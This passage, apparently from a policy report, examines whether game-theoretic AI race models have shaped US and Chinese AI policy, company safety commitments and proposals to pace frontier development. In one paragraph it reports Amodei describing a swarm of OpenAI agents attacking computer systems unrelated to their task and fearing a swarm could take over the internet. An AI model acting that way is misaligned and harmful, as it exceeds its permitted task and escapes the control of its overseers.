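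RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Abraham and colleagues started the project themselves, and one economist at Northwestern University and one at RAND reviewed it. Their result also gives some support to RAND's claim. A donor worried about catastrophe would presumably like to hear that countries should slow down, but they concluded that attempts to coordinate will probably fail if the prize outweighs the danger. Other think tanks give similar assurances. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded with Open Philanthropy's support, says in its *Funding Policy* that it chooses its topics from policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas.

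These assurances address the charge that donors buy conclusions, for which there is little evidence, but not the charge that donors influence which questions get studied. A donor can do that without interfering in the research, by choosing to back a leader whose priorities it shares. The gifts to RAND fell under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy (2024) explained that it admired Matheny's earlier work on technology and security at an intelligence research agency, the Georgetown centre and the White House.

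Some of the research is funded or produced outside the network. The Future of Life Institute paid for the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, and economists in ordinary university departments produced several of the 2026 models. People within the network also disagree about policy, including whether openness between rivals helps. But they mostly share the belief that AGI may arrive soon and that the contest to build it is among the most important policy questions. An official who doubts either point may find few well-funded studies that start from that doubt.

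Readers can allow for a funder's interests if they know about them. Abraham and colleagues name their funders near the front of the report, but RAND's newsletter about the model doesn't mention the funders.

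## What traces have race models left in AI policy?

An official may have read a race model, or played one as a game, and still have decided on other grounds. The clearest evidence of influence would be a decision in which officials cited a model and relied on its result. Borrowing a term from a model is weaker evidence than considering an option that officials would have overlooked without it. Each decision also has other possible explanations, including commercial interest, lobbying and much older ideas about how great powers compete.

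### As large a lead as possible

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking in a speech. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in something as fundamental as advanced chips.

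In the basic model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead is useful because it lets the leader take more precautions. The Commerce Department gave different reasons for its chip export controls, saying that China could use the chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Those reasons would justify the controls even if nobody were trying to build AGI.

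An official relying on the model would also have had to ask how much hostility the controls would cause. If controls lengthened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised the follower's enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at one half.

The personal connections are stronger evidence than the documents. Sullivan was speaking at a conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where the literature on AI races began, and he advised on technology and national security in the White House until the summer of 2022. But Sullivan rejected the commission's target of a two-generation lead, and he had an older precedent in CoCom, the joint system of export controls that the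 United States and its allies ran from 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc.

Industrial interest explains little of the decision to restrict chip exports, since American chip companies lost sales. The habit of denying military technology to a rival is enough to explain it, so the case that a race model influenced the decision is weak.

### A Manhattan Project and an action plan

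In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it its top recommendation of the year that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The programme would offer long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI its highest priority for supplies.

This is a race in the strict sense, with a finish line and a prize for reaching it first. But the best choice in RAND's model depends on how dangerous racing is. The commissioners' recommendation included no estimate of that danger. Like Nicholson in his 1903 railway memorandum, the commissioners did not ask what would happen if neither side built.

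Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays had predicted a government AGI project five months earlier, so they could have influenced the recommendation. But the commissioners left out his main reason for wanting a lead, which was to allow a slowdown at the most dangerous stage. The Manhattan Project is also the first comparison most Americans think of when they want the government to build something quickly. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, advised the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI to the armed forces. The idea of AGI as a prize probably came from the literature on AI, directly or through AI companies, but the case that a race model produced the recommendation is weak.

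The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, says on its first page that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The plan compares this with the space race. But the prize it describes is market share, which a country can win gradually, so a model in which one rival finishes first and the others get nothing fits the plan poorly.

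The plan also differs from the basic model on safety. It calls for more research on how AI systems work and how to control them, partly because the armed forces can't use systems that behave unpredictably. The plan treats this research as helpful in the race, whereas in the basic model each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit.

AI companies had asked for much of what the plan contains, including faster permits for data centres and fewer rules. In its submission, OpenAI warned about China's progress while asking for freedom from state laws and access to copyrighted material. Lobbying and the memory of Sputnik explain the plan better than any race model does, and the case that one influenced it is very weak.

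### Vance's question

Vice President Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, is a better candidate for the influence of race models. In his May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, he used the phrase "arms race component" for the part of the problem that concerned whether China would pause too. He feared that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

Vance was describing the cell in which A restrains and B speeds, and he gave it a very bad payoff. His question is closer to a race model than anything in the Action Plan, because he made the American decision depend on the Chinese one.

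The remark led to no policy against which it could be tested. In September 2026, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). He had held roughly the same position before *AI 2027* came out. There is a fair case that the scenario had conceptual use, but no sign that it changed what he wanted to do.

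### A telephone line and two pandas

President Trump has spoken bluntly of the prize that race models assign to the winner. On 13 September 2026 he played down calls for the government to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Eleven days later, when he received Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump argued for unfettered development to preserve the American lead.

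China and the United States nonetheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes the AI agreement as item seven. According to the White House, the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's list uses "AI".

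Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That precedent is linked to game theory because Schelling was among those who proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow before the two governments created one in 1963. But Schelling credited a thriller, *Red Alert*, with making governments aware of the need.

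His second model of surprise attack shows how such a line could help. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese network by accident. If each government's fear rises by half of any increase in the other's, the original alarm grows by a third. If a quick explanation cut that response from a half to a fifth, the alarm would grow by only about 4%. It is uncertain whether the new channel can do this, because Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

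A government could accept this arrangement in a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game, chicken or deadlock, because it doesn't limit anyone's speed. Accepting it therefore doesn't show that either side now prefers mutual restraint. About a week later, Trump turned down proposals for closer cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reported only a general call from Xi to coordinate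 against AI's risks and keep AI under human control, and didn't mention military decisions.

Bessent insisted that the agreement to involve humans in military AI decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and added that American companies had to keep their lead, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). John Strachey held a similar view before he read Schelling, believing that rivals' common interests could be kept separate from their conflict. But the agreement has a good deal to do with competition, because a commander who thinks the enemy's AI reacts faster has a reason to remove the human from his own decisions. If Bessent had been thinking in terms of a race model, he would probably have explained how each side could verify the other's compliance.

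The case that a race model influenced the talks is weak, partly because the agreement had ordinary precedents. Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024, and the commission that Schmidt chaired had recommended one in 2021.

Two weeks after the September summit, Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argued in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that both companies and governments face a prisoner's dilemma, since whoever slows down or discloses its failures bears the disadvantage alone. They concluded that the two countries should cooperate narrowly, on containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread. Governments had already agreed on an incident channel, so their use of the model supported continuing an existing policy.

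### What Beijing says about racing

Chinese leaders present themselves as opponents of an AI race. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. In July 2026 Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at an AI conference in Shanghai. He later said at the White House that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

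China's State Council published a plan in 2017 that aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese officials have not offered to slow down, and they object to American controls on chips. A country in second place has good reason to ask for common rules and an end to the restrictions that hold it back, whether or not its leaders fear the technology.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, criticised Amodei's September essay and warned that "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. There is no sign that China's position came from a race model. The phrase could describe a prisoner's dilemma, but Chinese leaders use much the same one about price wars between manufacturers at home. The position does show that they discuss mutual restraint as an option, at least in public.

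### Promises that depend on rivals

The best evidence of a race model's influence is a company document, OpenAI's Charter of April 2018. In it, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a competitive race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if another project with compatible values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

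This is an odd promise for a company to make, but it fits the advice of Armstrong and colleagues, who recommended in 2013 that teams merge. The idea could have reached OpenAI through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI later in 2015, wrote early that year that the book was the best thing he had seen on its subject. Both the advice and the book came before the promise, and older thinking about great powers or markets would hardly have suggested it. The case for conceptual use is fairly strong but incomplete, because there is no known draft or recollection that connects the relevant part of the book to the clause.

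OpenAI's staff also used game theory openly. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed five changes that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety, including more trust and a smaller gain from defecting alone. Each changes the payoffs or what a player expects its rival to do.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it follows for dangerous capabilities, included a plan for a rival that didn't cooperate. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would still keep its safeguards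 stronger than the rival's.

The third of these conditions depends on an assumption in RAND's model, that one accelerating country creates the full danger and a second adds nothing. If that is true, matching the rival does no harm, but if a second unsafe system adds to the danger, OpenAI's own rule forbids the adjustment. The promise to stay safer than the rival also makes the provision safer than the basic model, in which evenly matched teams undercut each other until they take no safety precautions. Two companies with the same rule would not lower their safety unless a third company without such a rule did so first, because neither would go below the other.

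But the provision doesn't prove that OpenAI took its reasoning from a model. Anthropic had included a similar exception in its own policy in October 2024, so OpenAI could have learned from a competitor. The phrase "race to the bottom" also comes from outside game theory. In 1974 William Cary, a former American financial regulator, wrote of a "race for the bottom" among states that loosened their company laws to attract business. Commercial pressure also gives any company a reason to want such an exception. There is a moderate case for conceptual influence, mainly because OpenAI's staff had analysed the same problem as a game six years earlier.

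### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but it removed that promise in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly.

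According to *Time*, Anthropic promised instead to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In the basic model too, only the leader can take extra care and still win, and how much care it can take depends on the size of its lead. The argument about careless rivals also resembles the preemption model, in which a player that thinks it is the safer one has more reason to hurry.

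The timing is evidence against a race model having caused Anthropic to change its policy. Anthropic had warned about competitive races since at least 2023, yet it kept its promise to pause for more than two years. By 2026, when it changed the policy, it had stronger competitors and far more money at stake, having raised $30 billion from investors that month. Governments had also not imposed the common rules that would have bound its rivals. There is a moderate case for conceptual influence, since a race model gives the same justification, but commercial pressure better explains the timing.

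### From pausing to pacing

That summer the discussion moved from pausing alone to slowing down together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, described how much of the company's work its AI models were doing. By May, more than 80% of the company's code came from Claude. A page at Fudan University in Shanghai described the accompanying proposal as a mechanism for leading laboratories to slow or pause training together, under strict limitations.

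In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among them. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed.

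In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Robert Aumann defined the term mathematically in 1976. A public letter signed by people at different companies can reduce the mutual doubt that leads to a race in a coordination game, in a way that private conversations can't. Schulman described the letter's purpose in game-theoretic terms, which is good evidence of conceptual use by one signatory, but employees don't decide how fast their companies move.

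Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. Earlier in the year, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) now proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Then democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

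Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He said he had seen no point in a pause in 2023 because that year's models were too weak to show the problems that mattered, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to pace when safety work moves faster.

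But their paper on pacing came out in the same month as the essay, and the employees' letter had already anticipated the plan in July, so the paper can't explain the plan. Modellers seem to have been working on a question that came from the companies. Like Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei named METR as a possible outside evaluator, but his precedent was the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

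Amodei's rule for dealing with China comes closest to a formula. As Bauschard summarised it, companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In the basic model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity. If enmity is 1, meaning that the follower considers a disaster no worse than losing, safety equals the lead and Amodei's rule is exactly right. If enmity is lower, the leader can be more careful than the rule allows, because the follower prefers a safe defeat to a dangerous attempt to win.

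Someone working from the model would therefore have looked for ways to make Beijing less afraid of losing, as well as ways to stay ahead. Amodei's plan relies on the lead and would protect it with strict chip controls. He could have reached his rule without any model, since it is common sense that a leader can give up its lead without falling behind. But he helped run research at OpenAI when it adopted its Charter, and he has discussed "races to the bottom" for years. The case that a particular model shaped the plan is weak, but there is a fairly strong case that the plan took its framing from race thinking, including the view that slowing has to be mutual.

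In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) objects to an assumption in many of the models, that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful developers can change the odds for everyone through a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become interested in the practice. In a model, this would mean that safety helps a company compete instead of slowing it down. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

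### Who would gain from pacing

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communications scholar Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was sincere but described the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic was ahead in the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. It already did much of the testing it wanted governments to require of everyone.

A simple example supports him. Suppose the leader is a year ahead of its nearest rival. If every company slows to half speed, the rival needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's current level, so the leader stays ahead for an extra year. But if the limit applies only at the frontier, the rival can continue at full speed until it catches up, and the leader loses its advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a rule would be enough to remove the danger, because only the most advanced firm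 creates that danger. Whether pacing protects incumbents therefore depends on who has to slow down.

Karpf also reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, had responded favourably. Their response is evidence against the idea that the plan helps only Anthropic, but it doesn't weaken the broader charge, because all three companies are large and would gain if newcomers found it harder to catch up.

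This objection has a legal side, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would harm their customers. A prisoner's dilemma between sellers usually benefits buyers, who get lower prices and better goods because the sellers can't cooperate. The argument for an exception is that fast AI development also endangers people who are neither buyers nor sellers. A model that counts only the developers' payoffs can't show whether that danger outweighs what customers would lose. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

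Karpf doubted that the evaluators would be independent. He said that evaluators paid as much as Anthropic's engineers would be funded by people with a stake in the company, while those paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. He argued that bank supervisors are different because governments place them in banks and can impose heavy fines. Without independent evaluators, companies would struggle to tell whether a rival was pacing, and in most models restraint depends on knowing that.

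The Chinese government also objected, because Amodei wanted China to join in pacing AI development while the United States kept denying it advanced chips and the machines to make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported the commerce ministry's angry response. Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model would predict some resistance, because a state that is behind needs a stronger reason to hold back, and controls designed to keep it behind make the offer less attractive.

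Bauschard argues that the essay contradicts itself because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, yet assumes that Chinese systems would obediently serve Beijing. This is only partly fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes says that Chinese projects might either lose control of their systems or keep control and use them to dominate democracies. But a race in which both sides may lose control is closer to a coordination game, while one in which the winner dominates is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei doesn't say which danger should count for more when the two call for different policies.

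Later that September, Trump gathered the heads of the leading companies at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies accepted outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards, which resemble the first of Amodei's steps, but they accepted no limit on speed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Such a promise doesn't change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, and it helps in a coordination game only if the companies believe each other.

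Amodei called the accord "a start". Two months later he proposed legislation that would require evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. A law could address Karpf's complaint that nobody would enforce the rules, but not his complaint that the companies were helping to write them.

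## Can a race model bring about the race it describes?

Officials rarely cite race models, but many American politicians take it for granted that the United States is in an AI race with China. Some critics think this belief helps to cause the race. In their account, officials in two rival countries learn, from a model or a summary of one, that the other side is bound to race. Each government speeds up to avoid falling behind, sees the other doing the same, and concludes that the model was right. This charge is easier to test than Rapoport's complaint that formal theory made people trust deduction too much, because it is more specific.

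### When a false prediction comes true

Under some conditions in RAND's model, predicting a race could cause one. If the expected loss from a catastrophe, c, is 20, the race is a coordination game, and a country should hold back if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. If two countries are each 90% sure of the other, both hold back and each gets 60. If a popular account of the race then lowers their confidence to 70%, both accelerate and each gets 40. The technology and both countries' aims are the same as before, so the prediction comes true only because the two governments believed it.

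If c is 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other. A model that predicts a race is then correct, and teaching it to officials changes nothing. So anyone who blames the prisoner's dilemma model for the AI race has to believe either that the rivals weren't already in a prisoner's dilemma or that the model changed what they wanted. A very large danger also makes the loop harder to start. If c is 100, each side's confidence would have to fall below 16% before either accelerated.

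As in Plous's perceptual dilemma, two governments caught in the loop would struggle to discover their mistake. A government that wrongly expects restraint can discover its mistake more easily because it will see its rival accelerate, though perhaps too late to catch up.

One country's decision to race can also lead the other to race. *Against racing to AGI* uses this point against the prisoner's dilemma, whose matrix compares racing with restraint while holding the rival's choice fixed. If the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1 are treated as amounts, racing yields 2 when the rival is certain to race in response. If restraint leaves only a 40% chance that the rival races, it yields 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. In general, restraint yields more than racing if it lowers the chance of the rival racing by more than 50 percentage points. But in a prisoner's dilemma played once, the rival would race even after seeing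 restraint, so the argument works only in a coordination game or over many rounds.

### How traders made a formula accurate

Sociologists call a theory performative if using it changes the thing it describes. Donald MacKenzie's *Is Economics Performative?* (2006) applies this idea to economics, with option pricing as its main example.

An option gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Suppose that a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow, and that an option lets its owner buy one tomorrow for $100. The option will be worth $10 or nothing. A trader who buys half a share and sells one option will have $45 tomorrow in either case, because the half share will be worth $55 with $10 owed to the option's owner, or $45 with nothing owed. Ignoring interest, a certain $45 tomorrow should cost $45 today. Half a share costs $50, so the option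 must be worth $5. If people are paying $7 for it, the trader can spend $43 to get a certain $45. Traders who know this will keep selling options until the price falls to about $5.

Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a far more general version of this calculation in 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the theory succeeded because traders used it to profit from mispriced options and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered a pattern that prices already followed. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide* recounts that the theory fit prices well until the stock market crash of 1987, which led investors to revise their models.

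To show that a model is performative, a researcher has to show that the world fitted it less well before people used it, and that their using it caused the improvement. Accuracy alone is not enough, since astronomers predict eclipses accurately without affecting them. According to MacKenzie and Millo, option prices pass this test. The test is harder to apply to AI, because developers were already competing when the first AI race model appeared in 2013, and the reward for winning has grown since then for other reasons.

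Option traders also found out quickly whether the formula was any good, because a bad one would have lost them money, but a government in a needless race gets no such correction.

### The name of the game

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested whether a game's name alone can change how people play it. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), they had American students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, calling it the Wall Street Game for some and the Community Game for others. The payoffs were identical. About a third of the Wall Street players cooperated in the first round, compared with about two thirds of the Community players.

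People who knew the players failed to predict which of them would cooperate, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. An experiment with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions, gave similar results. Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), which a law school uses in class, adds that most people who play under the Wall Street name earn fewer points individually as well as collectively.

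The name may have led each player to expect certain behavior from the other, even though it gave no information about the payoffs. In a repeated game, that expectation is enough to change a sensible player's choice. The name alone thus produced the first step of the loop. However, the experimenters gave both players the same label, whereas Washington can't choose what Beijing calls the contest, even if it calls its own plan *Winning the Race*.

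### What economics students do

An economics course teaches people much more of a theory than a label does. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students meet in groups of three, talk, and then play a prisoner's dilemma once with each of the other two. If both players cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other player got nothing. Each student received a single payment that included a random amount, so nobody could work out what the others had done.

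Economics majors defected in 60% of their choices and other students in 39%. Men defected more often than women, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remained after Frank and colleagues allowed for sex, year of study and the version of the experiment. The gap was only 3 points (29% against 26%) in groups that could exchange unenforceable promises to cooperate, compared with 25 points (72% against 47%) in the other groups.

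A separate questionnaire helps to explain the difference. It asked students what they would do if they knew what their partner would choose. Almost everyone would defect if their partner defected. If their partner cooperated, 58% of an advanced economics class would defect, but only 34% of other students would. Pessimism about the partner can't explain this gap, because the question specified the partner's choice. By their own account, most of the students outside economics preferred mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner. They had the preferences of a coordination game, although the monetary payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma. If economics courses caused the difference, they changed what students wanted as well as what they expected their partners to do.

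But students who chose economics may have differed from the start, since most of the gap was present early in the degree. In the groups without promises, it was 20 points among first- and second-year students and 30 among older ones. The gap was wider among older students because those outside economics defected less (40%, against 54% in the younger group), while economics majors defected at least 70% of the time in both age groups.

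Frank and colleagues also surveyed three classes at the start and end of a term, asking, for example, whether the students would return a lost envelope containing $100. Answers shifted towards dishonesty most in a microeconomics class whose instructor emphasised the prisoner's dilemma, less in another microeconomics class, and least in astronomy. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, pointed out that Frank and colleagues had reported no significance tests for the survey. When Yezer and colleagues repeated it with four classes, only two of sixteen changes were significant even at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce, and those two went in opposite directions.

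Yezer and colleagues then ran a test without telling the students. They left stamped, addressed envelopes, each containing ten $1 bills, in 64 classrooms. Students returned 18 of the 32 envelopes left before advanced economics classes (56%) and 10 of the 32 left before classes in other subjects (31%). The difference was significant only at the 10% level, but it goes against the idea that economists are less cooperative. The researchers suggested that economics students may just be more candid about selfishness when asked.

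The envelopes are better evidence about honesty than about races, because someone who finds a stranger's money has no rival who might defect first. The games are closer to an arms race, even though their stakes were artificial. Later work hasn't settled whether taking economics courses matters more than choosing the subject in the first place. Ifcher and Zarghamee report that Bauman and Rose (2011) found that both affected donations to charity, but that the courses had an effect only on students who weren't majoring in economics. If training were the main cause, its effect should have been clearest among the majors, unless they already gave so little that courses could hardly reduce it.

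### Rivals who weren't running

Governments have raced against rivals who were far behind or not competing at all. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two cases in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). In one, Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme after his armaments minister and physicists estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The American project went ahead, and in 1944 it cost 0.4% of US GDP.

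Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to begin in 1942, given how little they knew. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had established that Germany was not close to building a bomb, but the work continued. The project also helped create a real competitor, because the Soviet Union stole its secrets and built a bomb sooner.

The other case is the missile gap. *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (Institute for Global Affairs, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and that Kennedy came to office promising to close the gap. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, later revealed that a 1961 intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but the alarmists prevailed. Belfield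 and Ruhl argue that the American buildup brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

Neither fear came from a race model. The fear of a German atomic bomb began before von Neumann and Morgenstern published their book on game theory, and the belief in a missile gap came from faulty intelligence. A false belief about a rival can evidently lead a country to rush to build weapons even when no game-theoretic model is involved.

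The two beliefs also turned out differently. The Manhattan Project was secret, so it couldn't provoke Germany into racing, and Germany never raced. The Soviets did build a very large missile force later in the 1960s, and Wohlstetter found that American forecasts made after the missile gap usually underestimated it. A self-fulfilling belief would produce this sequence, but so would a long-standing Soviet plan to build a large force. The Pentagon study of 1995 attributed the size of the build-up mainly to the needs of the Soviet defence industry, which favours the second explanation.

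Such mistakes may be more likely with AI. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who has pointed out that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily. Its rivals may then spend heavily to match an advance that nobody has made.

### Race talk and China

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, for instance by discouraging rivals from working together on safety. An actual race could lead developers to cut corners and could increase the risk of conflict. The winner of a race could gain too much power over everyone else. They wanted researchers to look for other ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

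In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) take the first danger further, calling the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. They think the metaphor creates a security dilemma. They also think the belief was false to begin with, because AI has no finish line and a leader's discoveries spread quickly. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But o1's success showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

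Arbel and Tokson concede that a system able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns. This is a large exception, since Anthropic's models were already writing most of the company's code that month. If self-improvement produces a lasting lead, a model with a prize for coming first is a reasonable description of the race.

Their best example of race thinking in government comes from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". RAND's model produces a prisoner's dilemma under the same condition, when a head start is worth more than the danger it creates. Hegseth treated this as something Americans "must accept" rather than something to estimate.

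The loop can explain the AI race only if China was not already racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's AI Plus plan never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state AGI project would require. It also cites a report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of the officials later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger view, that the race between the two countries began as "a fiction" and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more cautious, judging that China does not *yet* appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They want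 the United States to avoid provoking it.

There is little direct evidence that American race talk has changed Chinese policy. Transformer reports one suggestive remark from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, held just as the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Race talk could well weaken whoever favours restraint inside the other government, but one remark doesn't establish a change of policy. American chip controls probably gave advocates of speed a better argument than race talk did, because they deprived Chinese developers of something they needed.

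### Races without models, and models against races

Britain competed with France in building warships in the nineteenth century, and with Germany before 1914, without game theory. According to the encyclopedia entry *arms race*, researchers who studied these contests came to emphasise strategic calculation over psychological bias. If they are right, the incentives that race models describe existed long before the models. AI companies have equally clear incentives to compete, since a better product attracts customers and investors. Critics of the idea that America is racing China maintain that the real race is between American companies. If so, it would continue even if every official stopped calling it a race.

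Belief in a model can also prevent what it predicts. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, describe how using a model can create conditions that contradict its assumptions. Richardson hoped for something like this when he wrote that his equations described people who did not stop to think. Two governments that believed they were in a prisoner's dilemma might agree on inspections and penalties, and so avoid the predicted race. Someone looking back might wrongly conclude that the model had been mistaken.

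A model that predicts restraint can also help bring it about. In the RAND example with c at 20, an account that raised each side's confidence that the other would hold back from 70% to 90% would be enough for both to do so. Relying on such an account is safe only if the rival has the preferences of a coordination game. If the rival would rather lead alone than have both sides hold back, a government that trusted the account would hold back alone and get its worst outcome.

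Teaching people about strategy also doesn't always make them more suspicious. Yezer and colleagues found that most of their students arrived believing that every market transaction has a winner and a loser, and had to learn that both sides can gain. John Strachey learned from Schelling that enemies can have interests in common.

### From students to governments

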